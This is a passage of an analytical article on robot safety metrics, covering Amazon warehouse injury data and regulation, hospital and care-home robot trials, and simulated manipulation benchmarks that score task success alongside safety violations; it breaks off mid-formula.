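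The Senate staff object that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses are that large. Those 168 also employ nearly 80% of workers in US warehouses of that size, so the comparison group is mostly Amazon's own workers. When the staff removed Amazon from the industry figures, Amazon's injury rate was almost twice that of the remaining warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

The comparison with other warehouses is more informative, but those warehouses may handle different goods, employ more experienced people or record fewer of their injuries. Amazon also points to its delivery operations, which had 6.3 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2023, against an industry average of 9.7. That rate counters the claim that Amazon is unusually dangerous everywhere, but it is little evidence of how safe pickers are when they work beside robots.

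### Injuries that never reach the record

An injury becomes recordable when it needs more than first aid, so a company can lower its recordable injury rate by changing how it treats injured workers. At one Amazon warehouse in Texas, OSHA counted 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022, of which the company had listed 7% as recordable. The warehouse's rate was so low that OSHA suspected recordable cases were missing. At a site in New York, OSHA found 11 unrecorded injuries from a six-week period.

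Amazon answers that these were small clerical errors, that its on-site clinics provide only first aid, and that workers may see an outside doctor at any time. It calls the total injury rate a "red herring". The company has a point, because a count that includes every small cut is a poor measure of serious harm. But a low share of recordable cases could mean either that most injuries were minor or that someone classified them as less serious than they were, and the only way to find out is to inspect the medical records.

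Safety targets are also subject to Goodhart's law. Austin Wendt, who ran the first-aid clinic at an Amazon warehouse near Seattle, told Reveal that managers offered pizza parties after a run of shifts without injuries. A falling injury rate there would have been poor evidence of safer work, because some workers kept quiet about their pain so that colleagues wouldn't lose the pizza.

Injury rates can also miss dangerous events that hurt few people, such as the fires at two robotic warehouses of the British online grocer Ocado. The fire that destroyed its Andover warehouse in February 2019 began with an electrical fault in a battery-charging unit. Ocado traced a second fire, at Erith in July 2021, to a collision between three robots. Neither explanation includes a speed target. A busier or faster grid might make collisions more likely, but investigators would need the robots' traffic records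 to tell whether it did so at Erith.

### What regulators could prove

Washington State's safety regulator issued four citations to Amazon in 2021 and 2022, accusing it among other things of knowingly putting workers at risk of injury. Amazon appealed, and after six weeks of testimony a judge threw out the citations in July 2024, ruling that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. According to Amazon, the judge had also heard evidence that Soteria was flawed. Amazon won again at the next stage, and in October 2024 the state was planning a further appeal.

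The ruling deserves more weight than either side's press releases because the judge heard witnesses from both. But the judge was deciding whether the state had proved its case, and the state's failure to prove a hazard does not show that there is none.

Some months later, the federal regulator, OSHA, settled its own case and, according to Amazon, withdrew all but one of its ergonomic citations. The settlement imposed no general limit on Amazon's picking speed and left the underlying question open. OSHA may have dropped so many citations because of weak evidence, the cost of litigation or both.

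### Laws on work quotas

Some states have tried to regulate the targets directly, which avoids having to prove that a particular pace injured somebody. By December 2024, four had passed laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and what happens if they miss them, according to the Senate staff. In June 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million under the state's law for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon denied having fixed quotas and appealed.

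A duty to disclose quotas doesn't by itself slow the pace of work. It may help a worker who can show that a target leaves no time to fetch a ladder, but another worker may only learn exactly how fast to go. The effect of disclosure also depends on what counts as a quota. A fixed target of 350 items an hour is easy to write on a notice, but a policy of warning the slowest 5% of workers is harder to express as a number because the threshold changes with everyone else's speed.

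The federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act would have gone further by banning quotas that stop workers from following safety rules or using the toilet, and by requiring OSHA to write a standard on strains and other ergonomic injuries. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

It isn't yet clear whether the state laws have reduced injuries. A before-and-after comparison would count improvements that Amazon was making nationwide as effects of the laws. A better test would compare changes in injuries and pick rates at similar warehouses in states with and without a law. If injuries fell while the pace stayed the same, the quota law probably wasn't the cause. Recorded injuries could rise at first if workers became less afraid to report them.

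## Robots in hospitals, care homes and home care

Amazon can keep its Hercules robots away from people, but a robot that brings medicine to hospital beds has to work near patients, many of whom are too frail or confused to step aside. A bump that wouldn't bother a warehouse worker could knock a frail person over. An overcautious robot mostly reduces output in a warehouse, but in a hospital it can also harm patients by delivering their medicine late.

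The clearest evidence that delay matters comes from intensive care, where some hospitals use telepresence robots to let a remote doctor see and examine patients. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* (Teng, Ding and See, 2022) reviewed 33 studies, 21 of them on telepresence. Response times fell by as much as 95.8%, and reported reductions in deaths and complications ranged from 25% to 59%. The studies reporting fewer deaths and complications were observational, so other changes in the same units may explain part of the improvement. Patients also benefited from reaching a doctor sooner, which probably depended little on how fast the robot drove.

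An average delivery time can hide dangerous delays. One cart might take 20 minutes on every trip, while another takes 10 minutes on 95% of trips but gets stuck at a lift on the rest and takes two hours. The second cart has the better average, at 15.5 minutes. But if a painkiller has to arrive within half an hour, the second cart is late on one trip in 20, while the first is never late.

### A robotic nurse assistant in Singapore

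*An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested a humanoid robot called Florence on a general medicine ward at Alexandra Hospital. Florence drove to the bedside, identified the patient by face recognition, and then either measured vital signs, delivered medicine, or delivered small items such as refreshments. Sixty-seven patients each took part in one supervised trial. The researchers analysed 390 videos, surveyed 53 of the patients and held group discussions with 11 nurses.

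Most patients liked the robot, and 87% considered it safe. But half reported long waits, and one in five wanted it to move faster. Lim and colleagues attribute the waits to navigation errors and failures to detect faces. They add that Florence was programmed to move slowly and sometimes needed several attempts at a task. They don't separate these causes, so it isn't clear how much a higher speed would have shortened the waits.

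Florence still posed some danger when moving slowly. When a nurse deliberately stood in front of it, the robot braked suddenly and tipped a little. The nurse worried about colleagues hurrying out of a cubicle into its path. A tall robot that stops abruptly to avoid hitting someone could fall on them, and a higher speed would probably make that more likely.

The robot could also put patients at risk by standing too far away. To have their blood oxygen measured, patients had to put a finger into a sensor on a platform that extended from the robot. The sensor did not fit properly for 60% of them, because they placed their finger incorrectly or had difficulty leaning forward. Some strained to reach it, and a nurse warned that a patient prone to falls might fall out of bed. If the hospital counted only completed measurements, a reading taken while a patient leaned dangerously far out of bed would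 count the same as any other.

Nurses accepted that the robot took longer, particularly for low-value tasks such as item delivery. Lim and colleagues argue that the balance between speed and reliability needs more careful thought for medicines because the consequences are serious. A late dose can leave someone in pain, and a dose that reaches the wrong patient is worse. The nurses also said that handing over a medicine is only part of giving it. Florence told patients to take their medicine but could not check that they had, and a frail patient might drop or spill it.

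These concerns would have mattered more with typical patients. The trial included only English speakers without physical or cognitive impairments, and fewer than a third were over 60. One nurse estimated that 80% of people need help taking their medicine. A nurse manager suggested keeping the robot in one cubicle with younger patients who could walk. That would keep the robot within its capabilities, but the hospital would then have to report how many patients it had excluded, because a high success rate among the fittest patients would be weak evidence of how the robot would perform with the rest of the ward.

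The nurses doubted that Florence would make them more productive. To have the robot deliver an item, a nurse had to fetch the item, load it and start the robot from a dashboard. Several found it simpler to take the item to the patient themselves. *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, a study of staff in Canada, similarly found that maintenance and troubleshooting added tasks to the routines of teams that were already short-staffed.

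Any figure for nursing time saved by a robot should be net of the time nurses spend on it. If a nurse needs four minutes to deliver a medicine by hand and two minutes to load the robot, the apparent saving is two minutes a trip. But if one trip in five goes wrong and takes a nurse six minutes to sort out, the average saving falls to 48 seconds a trip, and if one in three goes wrong, there is no saving.

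### A medicine robot in Finnish homes

Home-care workers in Finland may visit an older person up to five times a day, sometimes only to make sure they take their medicine. Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of robot for medication management*, studied a tabletop robot that takes over this task. Staff load it with two weeks of medicine in single-dose bags. When a dose is due, the robot gives spoken instructions and sound signals and dispenses the bag. If the client ignores the reminders, the robot locks and only staff can open it.

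The trial took place in eastern Finland in 2021 and compared 64 clients in an area that was introducing the robot with 46 in an area that was not. Staff had judged all the clients able to use the robot, and did not propose it for people with problems such as poor eyesight or memory disorders. Staff recorded the minutes they spent on each part of medication work over five weekdays, once before the robot arrived and again one and two months later.

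The table gives the results for the clients with robots. The third row is calculated from the first two, assuming the recorded average is in minutes per visit.

| | Before | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in five days | 878 | 93 | 66 |
| Average recorded time (minutes) | 6.49 | 16.37 | 16.74 |
| Total time per client (minutes) | 89 | 24 | 17 |
| Published time, adjusted for visits per day (minutes) | 54.2 | 40.8 | 34.9 |

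Visits fell from almost three a day per client to about one every five days. The main reported result is a drop in time from 54.2 to 34.9 minutes, but the unadjusted average more than doubled. Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues label that average as a per-client figure and write that total time for medication management increased.

It is more likely to be a figure per visit. In the comparison group, 670 visits of 5.15 minutes each come to 75 minutes per client, almost exactly the paper's adjusted figure of 75.2 minutes for that group. On this reading, total time per client fell by 81% in the robot group. The published saving is smaller, probably because the adjustment treats the number of visits as unchanged, although the robot saves time mainly by cutting visits. Staff didn't record travel as part of medication work, so the full saving in this rural region may have been even larger.

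The remaining visits were longer because staff had to load the robot and teach clients, including how to use it. Staff recorded less time monitoring the effects of medicines, with the average falling from 0.39 minutes before the robot to 0.18 two months later. If those are also figures per visit, monitoring fell from more than five minutes per client over the five days to about 11 seconds. That may exaggerate the change. Staff in the comparison group recorded almost no monitoring at any point, perhaps because they did it during other tasks and didn't write it down.

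A measure of staff time saved counts shorter monitoring as a benefit, whether or not anyone needed the monitoring, and does not show whether clients took their medicine. For example, 64 clients taking almost three doses a day would take about 175 doses in total. If the share taken correctly fell from 98% to 95% when the visits stopped, clients would miss about five more doses a day, but the staff time saved would be the same as if the share had risen from 95% to 98% and they had missed about five fewer.

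Either outcome is plausible. The robot offers each dose at the right time, which a worker delayed at the previous house can't always do, and locking away a missed dose may prevent someone from taking it too close to the next one. But a visiting worker may notice swollen ankles or new confusion, and Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues warn that fewer visits could increase loneliness. They report no harm during the trial and expect the robot to reduce errors, but the outcomes they measured were visits and working time. They call for research on medication incidents and on whether people take their medicines as prescribed.

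Some of the data may be easy to collect, since staff can already use the robot to monitor how clients manage their medicines. A home-care service could publish the share of doses that clients removed on time alongside the minutes saved. This would reveal a large drop in adherence that wouldn't appear in the time sheets, although it wouldn't prove that clients swallowed the tablets.

### Hospital delivery robots

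Delivery carts don't need to touch patients, so hospitals can judge them much as warehouses do. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cart that carries bags of intravenous medicine from the pharmacy to the wards at a hospital in Qingdao, China. It can serve four departments on one trip and carry up to 300 kg on a rack. Its specified speed is 2.0 m/s, which is above the 1.6 m/s that ISO 13855 uses for a walking person, but the paper doesn't report how fast the cart travelled when people were in the corridor.

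The time needed to deliver the same number of bags fell from 103 to 70 minutes, and seven delivery workers could now serve 40 wards, up from 20. Deliveries to the wrong place also became less common. In the abstract, the rate falls from 0.033% to 0.0073%, but the figures in the results table are ten times as high. The relative improvement is the same in both versions. At the pharmacy's volume of about 3,500 bags a day, the lower rate means one error every four days after the change, and the higher one means two or three errors every day.

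The cart may not account for all of the improvement, because the hospital introduced automatic labelling and upgraded its packaging software at the same time. Xu and colleagues report no incidents with the delivery robots and no late medicines in the three months after the change, but they acknowledge that they did not measure patient outcomes. As a sensible precaution against delay, staff take over the delivery at once if the cart leaves its route, breaks down or gets stuck at a lift.

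Raising a cart's speed has diminishing returns, because much of a hospital trip is spent waiting. The next table uses an invented route with 120 metres of corridor and four minutes of waiting at lifts and doors. The cart takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes gently, at 1 m/s², so it doesn't tip or throw its load.

| Cart's speed | Trip time | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 8 minutes | 0.23 m |
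| 1 m/s | 6 minutes | 0.70 m |
| 2 m/s | 5 minutes | 2.40 m |

Raising the cart's speed from 0.5 to 1 m/s saves two minutes and adds about half a metre to its stopping distance. Doubling the speed again to 2 m/s saves only one more minute and adds another 1.7 metres. The hospital could save that same minute by giving the cart priority at the lift, without lengthening its stopping distance.

To make tests of hospital robots more comparable, Rondoni, Scotto di Luzio and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation benchmarking for autonomous mobile robots in hospital environment*, proposed a series of standard tests of increasing difficulty, with numerical measures of performance. They applied the tests to two robots, HOSBOT and TIAGo. According to Mir, Nishwa and Lee (2026), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the measures account for obstacles on the route. This makes results easier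 to interpret, since a robot that crosses an empty corridor in 30 seconds has done an easier task than one that takes 40 seconds to get round two parked beds.

Mir and colleagues found very high rates of navigation without human assistance across several hospital experiments. This measure is stricter than arrival alone, because a trip fails if a nurse has to free the robot. But the conditions were favourable. Rondoni and colleagues used controlled corridors with obstacles in set positions, and another team ran its robots in quarantine zones with few people about. Mir and colleagues say that crowded corridors, stretchers and wheelchairs, among other factors, could lower performance elsewhere, and that researchers had not systematically evaluated access to lifts.

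*Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of how robots move among people, found that most navigation benchmarks focus on success rate, path length and travel time, and only a minority account for the people nearby.

*Development of smart patient care robot with enhanced autonomous navigation* shows why developers often begin with simpler conditions. A better map raised the robot's success rate at narrow hospital doorways by more than 30%, so even an empty doorway had been a serious obstacle. The team left navigation around people in motion, such as patients and staff, for future work. The robot relied on a single two-dimensional laser scanner, which measures distances in one flat slice of the room and could miss a foot below that slice or a bedside table above it. The team plans to add three-dimensional sensors.

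### Collisions, falls and feeling unsafe

Researchers can also ask the people who work around a robot whether it bumps into them. Haba, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) did this in *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, which tested whether a companion robot would comfort staff at two Japanese care facilities after the 2024 Noto earthquake. The robot, LOVOT, weighs 4.2 kg and moves around by itself. It made no measurable difference to the staff's wellbeing.

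The analysis covered 49 staff in three units. Each unit had the robot for two periods of two weeks, and after each period staff used a five-point scale to rate collisions with the robot, falls or accidents it caused, and how unsafe they felt around it. Nobody reported an injury or other adverse event. The median collision score was 1 in the dementia and general care units, but 3 in the short-stay unit in both periods. The short-stay clients were more mobile, so the robot may have had more people to collide with.

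A median of 3 is consistent with no adverse events, because a collision with such a light robot will usually do no harm. Counting only injuries would have missed the difference between the units. A collision could still trip an unsteady resident, and Haba and colleagues recommend more care over where the robot operates if frail people may enter the area.

Safety scores did not differ significantly between the two periods. But the robot was present in both, so the comparison can't show whether the units were safer without it. The study was also small and short, and the researchers questioned staff, not residents.

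None of the care studies described here links a speed target to an injured patient. They offer little reassurance, though, because none tested what happens when a manager sets a target and staff or engineers speed up the robot to meet it. The Singapore trial excluded the patients most likely to get hurt, the Finnish trial measured working time, and the Qingdao trial measured deliveries and errors. The concern about speed in care therefore rests on the physics of stopping and on experience in factories and warehouses. Although this isn't evidence that such harm has occurred in care, it is a good reason to test for harm before raising a robot's speed.

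### The standard for personal care robots

ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for robots that work close to people outside industry, including the conditions under which physical contact is acceptable. The first edition, from 2014, covered personal care robots. According to ISO, it did not adequately address the hazards of particular types of robot because the market was at an early stage and there was little practical experience. Some of its requirements also did not reflect the limits of the parts that manufacturers could buy.

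Correcting that second fault could improve safety or weaken it. A requirement that no available part can meet protects nobody if manufacturers ignore the standard, but relaxing it to suit the parts on sale may leave a hazard in place. The effect on safety depends on whether the new edition requires other protection, such as a lower speed, where it accepts a less capable sensor.

The second edition of ISO 13482 was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to a 2026 version, so the new edition may have since come out. As its title suggests, the draft applies to service robots generally, in both homes and businesses.

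The new edition of the standard excludes medical applications, so it won't cover everything on a ward. A 2024 ISO draft also contained no requirements for robots that carry people. The industrial standard, ISO 10218-2, doesn't fill these gaps. A hospital buying a machine to lift patients would probably have to look to the rules for medical devices, and shouldn't assume that a certificate for a delivery cart covers the same risks.

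### Staffing, restraints and pressure ulcers in Japan

Research on Japanese nursing homes comes closer to measuring how robots affect residents. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, uses surveys that recorded which robots each home had and what tasks they performed. It tracks staffing and productivity, but also the use of physical restraints and the frequency of pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying or sitting in one position for too long.

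Nursing homes that adopted robots employed more staff and kept them longer, used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), which draws on surveys from 2020 and 2022, reports that homes with robots had 2% higher productivity and revenue, 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer falls at night. The gain in productivity was small compared with the improvement in care, so a home that looked only at productivity might have decided that the robots weren't worth the money.

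These are associations, although ITIF describes them as effects. Following the same homes over time helps rule out fixed differences between them, such as location, but not changes that coincided with the robots' arrival, such as a new manager or a government grant that also paid for more staff. The pandemic began between the two surveys and may have affected some homes more than others.

"Robot" also covers very different equipment in this research. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* lists three groups: devices that help staff lift residents, machines that help residents move, use the toilet or bathe, and monitoring systems that alert staff when someone has left their bed or fallen. Monitoring systems had the strongest association with less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers, according to I Advance Senior Care's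 *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes*. A monitoring sensor can't collide with anyone, so these results are weak evidence about the safety of robots that move through a building or handle people.

However, in a research brief for the Cato Institute, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report that care homes with robots that help residents move had more falls. They suggest that problems can arise when vulnerable residents use new technology to become more mobile.

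Falls can increase even when a robot makes each hour of walking safer, because residents may walk more. If a resident walks for one hour a day and falls once in every 500 hours of walking, they fall about 0.7 times a year. With a robot's help, the same resident might walk for two hours a day and fall once in every 700 hours, or about once a year. Whether the extra walking is worth the extra falls depends on how badly the resident gets hurt and how much they value walking.

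A nursing home that measured safety only by falls could improve its score by keeping residents in chairs, with belts if necessary. Those residents would lose strength and might develop pressure ulcers. When researchers count restraints and ulcers as well as falls, a home can't appear safer just by restricting its residents' movement.

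## Scoring task success and safety together

Researchers who test learned policies have begun to score safety alongside success. For each attempt, they record whether the robot finished the task and whether it broke a safety condition.

### Four rates from the same attempts

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for four rates over $N$ attempts. Let $S_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and let $V_i$ be 1 if the attempt breaks a safety condition and 0 otherwise.

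$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i\qquad\text{violation rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i V_i$$

$$\text{safe success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(1-V_i)\qquad\text{unsafe success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_iV_i$$

Every success is either safe or unsafe, so

$$\text{success rate}=\text{safe success rate}+\text{unsafe success rate}$$

Suppose two policies make 100 attempts each, and neither breaks a condition in an attempt that fails.

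| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 80 | 65 |
| Unsafe successes | 30 | 5 |
| Safe successes | 50 | 60 |

X has the higher success rate, but Y leads by 60 to 50 on safe successes.

If a developer publishes only X's success rate of 80% and violation rate of 30%, readers cannot tell whether X or Y has the higher safe success rate. Suppose X made 100 attempts. If all 30 violations happened in successful attempts, its safe success rate is 50%. If 20 of them happened in the 20 failed attempts, the rate is 70%, which is higher than Y's. The evaluator therefore has to record both success and violations for each attempt.

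A safe success rate doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from a dangerous one, so a policy with 60 safe successes that drops a heavy load in the other 40 attempts would score the same as Y. It also ignores time. If X worked 20% faster than Y, it would match Y's safe successes per hour but have 36 unsafe successes for every 5 of Y's. Both problems are visible if the developer also publishes the violation rate and the throughput.

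Readers also have to check how a paper defines "success". *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses "success rate" for the share of attempts that reach the goal with no violations, so X's success rate would be 50% there and 80% in most other papers.

### How a benchmark checks each step

Kim and colleagues surveyed research up to April 2026 and found a shortage of safety benchmarks for robots that handle objects. Three benchmarks that appeared later that year, SafeManip, ManiGuard and SafeStage, score task success and safety separately.

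Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, added safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks, RoboCasa365 in kitchens and LIBERO on tabletops. The checks cover eight kinds of hazard, including collisions, dropped objects, contamination from raw food and reaching into a half-open drawer. Many of these depend on the order of events, which a simple count of collisions can't capture. The researchers therefore write their conditions in a temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences. The rule for a stable grasp is, in simplified form,

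$$\Box\big(\text{grasped}\rightarrow(\text{stable}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{released})\big)$$

The box means "at every step" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until", so whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it.

Software turns each rule into a monitor with a few possible states. The monitor checks the simulator twenty times per simulated second to see whether the robot has grasped the object, whether the grasp is stable and whether the robot has let go. A new grasp moves the monitor from "waiting" to "holding", and a clean release moves it back. If the object slips in between, the monitor records a violation. It resets once the robot has recovered, so it can count a second slip in the same attempt. Taken literally, the rule would also penalise a robot still holding the object correctly when the attempt ends, so the working version makes an exception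 for this case.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of logic, but its 200 household tasks were designed around the safety conditions. In one group of tasks, the robot must close a jar before lifting it. In another, it must remove an object from crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. The researchers also varied each task in four ways, such as changing an object's colour or rewording the instruction, while keeping the safety condition the same.

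SafeStage has 97 tasks, each with a safe solution and a more direct unsafe one. In 27 of them, the hazard is present at the start, such as a bottle standing on the coffee can the robot has to move. Another 40 test the movement, for example carrying a dumbbell past a pair of glasses. The last 30 test what the robot leaves behind, so the simulation runs for five more seconds after the robot reaches the goal, in case an orange rolls off its plate, for example. Luo and colleagues detect violations by checking for particular events and positions instead of using temporal logic. In the coffee can task, the robot commits a violation if it starts to move the can before the bottle is safe.

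| | SafeManip | ManiGuard | SafeStage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 kitchen, 40 tabletop | 200, each in five versions | 97 |
| Policies | Seven | Four fine-tuned, three of them also tested untuned | Four |
| Attempts | 50 per task and policy | 3,000 per policy | 30 per task, policy and instruction |
| Main result | 29–42% of kitchen attempts and 3–27% of tabletop attempts broke a condition | 7.5–29.8% safe success after fine-tuning | 33.7% success, 9.8% safe success |

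In SafeStage, about 71% of successful attempts were unsafe, compared with between 6% and 21% for the fine-tuned policies in ManiGuard. These figures are not a direct comparison of how dangerous the policies were, because SafeStage's tasks offer the robot an unsafe shortcut and its policies had no training on them, while ManiGuard fine-tuned its policies on safe demonstrations of its tasks. Neither figure estimates how often a robot would act unsafely in an ordinary kitchen.

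### Is success a sign of safety?

SafeManip offers some support for judging safety by success. Huang and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number of opportunities for a violation, such as the number of grasps for the grasp rule. By this measure, failed attempts were 1.7 to 7 times as risky as successful ones for every policy in both sets of tasks. This makes sense because a dropped object can both break a safety condition and ruin the task, and failing robots tend to retry and bump into things. A manager who sees a robot's failure rate climb therefore has good reason to check its safety.

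Success is a less reliable guide for choosing between policies. On the tabletop tasks, the more successful policies had far fewer violations per opportunity, with a correlation of −0.99. On the kitchen tasks the correlation was +0.66, but the comparison included only five policies and the correlation was not statistically significant. The kitchen results better support the conclusion that success did not predict safety there than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the most capable policies are often the least safe.

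Another of their tests supports this. They compared three ways of training the same model, GR00T N1.5, on the kitchen tasks. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the policies still committed about five violations per 100 opportunities. The better-trained policies dropped fewer objects but spilled or misplaced the contents of containers more often.

The results from SafeStage suggest that the type of hazard matters. The table is calculated from the published rates for all four policies.

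| Hazard | Successful attempts with a violation | Failed attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Present at the start | 87% | 94% |
| During the movement | 51% | 77% |
| Left behind at the end | 84% | 35% |
| All tasks | 71% | 69% |

Successful attempts were less likely than failed ones to create hazards during the movement, but more likely to leave hazards at the end. A robot that never gets the orange to the plate probably can't leave it balanced on the rim. Across all the tasks, knowing that an attempt succeeded was almost no help in predicting whether it was safe.

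### Robots that seem safe because they do nothing

A robot can avoid knocking things over by not moving. Under ManiGuard's rule for the jar, a robot passes if it closes the jar before lifting it or if it never touches the jar. Peng and colleagues chose this form of rule because otherwise an idle robot would count as unsafe.

Three policies tested without fine-tuning completed 78% to 83% of attempts without a violation, but accomplished at most 1.8% of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of the apparently safe attempts, the robot did not touch anything relevant to the task.

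To correct for this, Peng and colleagues call an attempt engaged once any part of the arm touches a relevant object, and calculate the violation rate among engaged attempts only:

$$\text{violation rate}=\text{share of attempts engaged}\times\text{engaged violation rate}$$

By this measure, the untuned policies violated a condition in 30% to 54% of engaged attempts. The worst was $\pi_{0.5}$, from Physical Intelligence. It engaged in 41% of attempts and violated a condition in 54% of those, for an overall violation rate of about 22%. After fine-tuning, it engaged in 84% of attempts but violated a condition in only 21% of those, so the overall rate fell to 17.5%.

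Its predecessor, $\pi_0$, also became safer per engaged attempt, but fine-tuning made it engage so much more often that its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%. The overall rate for SmolVLA, a smaller model, more than doubled, from 16.8% to 37.3%. The rate per engaged attempt is the fairer measure of these policies' skill, but the overall rate would matter more to somebody standing beside the robot, who is exposed to every violation, including those that happen only because the robot has become more active.

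The engaged rate can also overrate a robot that does very little. One touch counts as engagement, so a policy that taps the jar and then freezes would get a perfect score. On the crowded tableware tasks, no policy ever broke a condition, yet safe success rates ranged from 0% to 81%.

### From simulation to a real arm

SafeManip and SafeStage ran entirely in simulation, and ManiGuard mostly did. Their monitors read exact positions and contacts from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate these with cameras and force sensors.

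The automatic checks seem accurate within the simulations. Luo and colleagues had people judge 240 videos without seeing the software's verdicts. The reviewers also identified about 96% of the violations that the software reported, and the software missed about 1% of the violations that the reviewers saw. However, a person watching a video may miss a light touch, so the reviewers' judgments were not a perfect standard.

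Peng and colleagues also compared simulation with a real Franka arm. They ran three fine-tuned policies in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real attempts for each policy in each setting. Across the 12 combinations, simulated and real success rates were closely correlated (0.91), as were safe success rates (0.88), but violation rates were not (0.09). The real scenes were approximate copies, and a human operator scored them instead of the monitor, which may explain part of the mismatch. For now, a simulated safe success rate seems useful for deciding which policy to test next, but a simulated violation rate is a poor predictor of the real rate.

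### Four ways to combine output and safety

A buyer who has both figures still has to choose a robot. The next example keeps X and Y and adds a clumsy policy W, a cautious policy Z and a robot that never moves. Each makes 100 attempts, and all violations happen in successful attempts.

| Policy | Successes | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 30 |
| Y | 65 | 5 |
| W | 60 | 12 |
| Z | 40 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

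Four common methods rank them as follows.

| Method | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, a violation costs half a success | X, Y, W, Z, Idle |
| Weighted sum, a violation costs ten successes | Z, Y, Idle, W, X |
| Most successes with at most 10 violations | Y, Z, Idle (X and W exceed the cap) |
| Strict priority for fewer violations | Idle, Z, Y, W, X |
| Trade-off curve | X, Y, Z and Idle are on the curve, W is below it |

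A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for each violation from the number of successes. It is simple, and it can give a crushed finger a larger penalty than a scratched cup. But the result depends on the weight given to violations, which somebody has to choose. X scores highest if each violation subtracts less than 0.6 successes, Y between 0.6 and 6.25, Z between 6.25 and 40, and the idle robot above 40. The safe success rate also has a built-in weight. In this example it equals successes minus violations, so each violation cancels one success.

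The usual mathematical form of a cap on expected harm is the constrained Markov decision process. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, defines it as finding the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for progress at step $t$, $c_t$ is the safety cost at that step, and $d$ is the cap. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many attempts. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes how a developer can also set a separate cap for each kind of harm. With separate caps, a policy can't offset extra collisions by spilling less.

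A cap is easier to explain to a safety officer than a weight, but the formula doesn't reward staying well below it. Suppose a site uses policy Y, with 5 violations per 100 attempts, under a cap of 10. If it switches to policy X for a fifth of its attempts, its successes rise from 65 to 68 and its violations double to 10. This counts as an improvement under the formula because successes rise and violations don't exceed the cap.

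The cap also applies to an average. One violation in every ten attempts, each with a cost of 1, gives the same expected cost as one in every thousand with a cost of 100. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, points out that such a cap can't certify any individual action.

Strict priority compares safety first and uses output only to break ties. This prevents a developer from trading injuries for speed, but if followed literally, it selects the idle robot. A similar problem arises when the safety conditions make the job impossible. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the example of forbidden areas that block the whole path, so the highest possible rate of safely reaching the goal is zero.

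A safety threshold avoids some of this paralysis. Under the rules for protective separation distance, for example, any speed that leaves the arm enough room to stop is acceptable, and the site may choose the most productive one. The arm must meet this requirement every time, whereas a cap on expected harm only has to hold on average.

Telling a policy to put safety first is much less effective than enforcing it. Huang and colleagues gave a version of GR00T a long instruction that listed eight kinds of hazard and said safety had priority over success. Its success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, but its violation rate fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. (The paper elsewhere reports 54.7% success and a 35.5% violation rate for what seems to be the same policy, so the levels are uncertain.) When Luo and colleagues described the exact hazard in the instruction, safe success fell from 9.8% to 5.9% and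 the violation rate rose slightly. The policies probably had little training on instructions of this kind, so these results are better evidence about prompting than about strict priority as a principle.

The trade-off curve requires no weight or cap. It plots successes against violations and leaves out any policy that another beats on both. Only W drops out here, because Y has more successes and fewer violations. The curve also shows how many more violations come with extra successes. Moving from Z to Y adds 25 successes and 4 violations, while moving from Y to X adds 15 successes and 25 violations. Many buyers would accept only the first exchange. But the curve doesn't identify a single best policy, so a manager under pressure for output can defend X by pointing out that it is on the curve too. Publishing the curve and then setting a cap before anyone knows which supplier the cap favours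 would make that harder.

### Training policies under a safety constraint

Developers can also build safety into the training. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, policies that learned from reward alone scored well but exceeded the safety limits, as *Physical AI* recounts. The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty for safety costs and adjust its weight automatically. *SafeDojo* uses this rule after each round of practice:

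$$\eta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \eta+\alpha(\bar c-d)\big)$$

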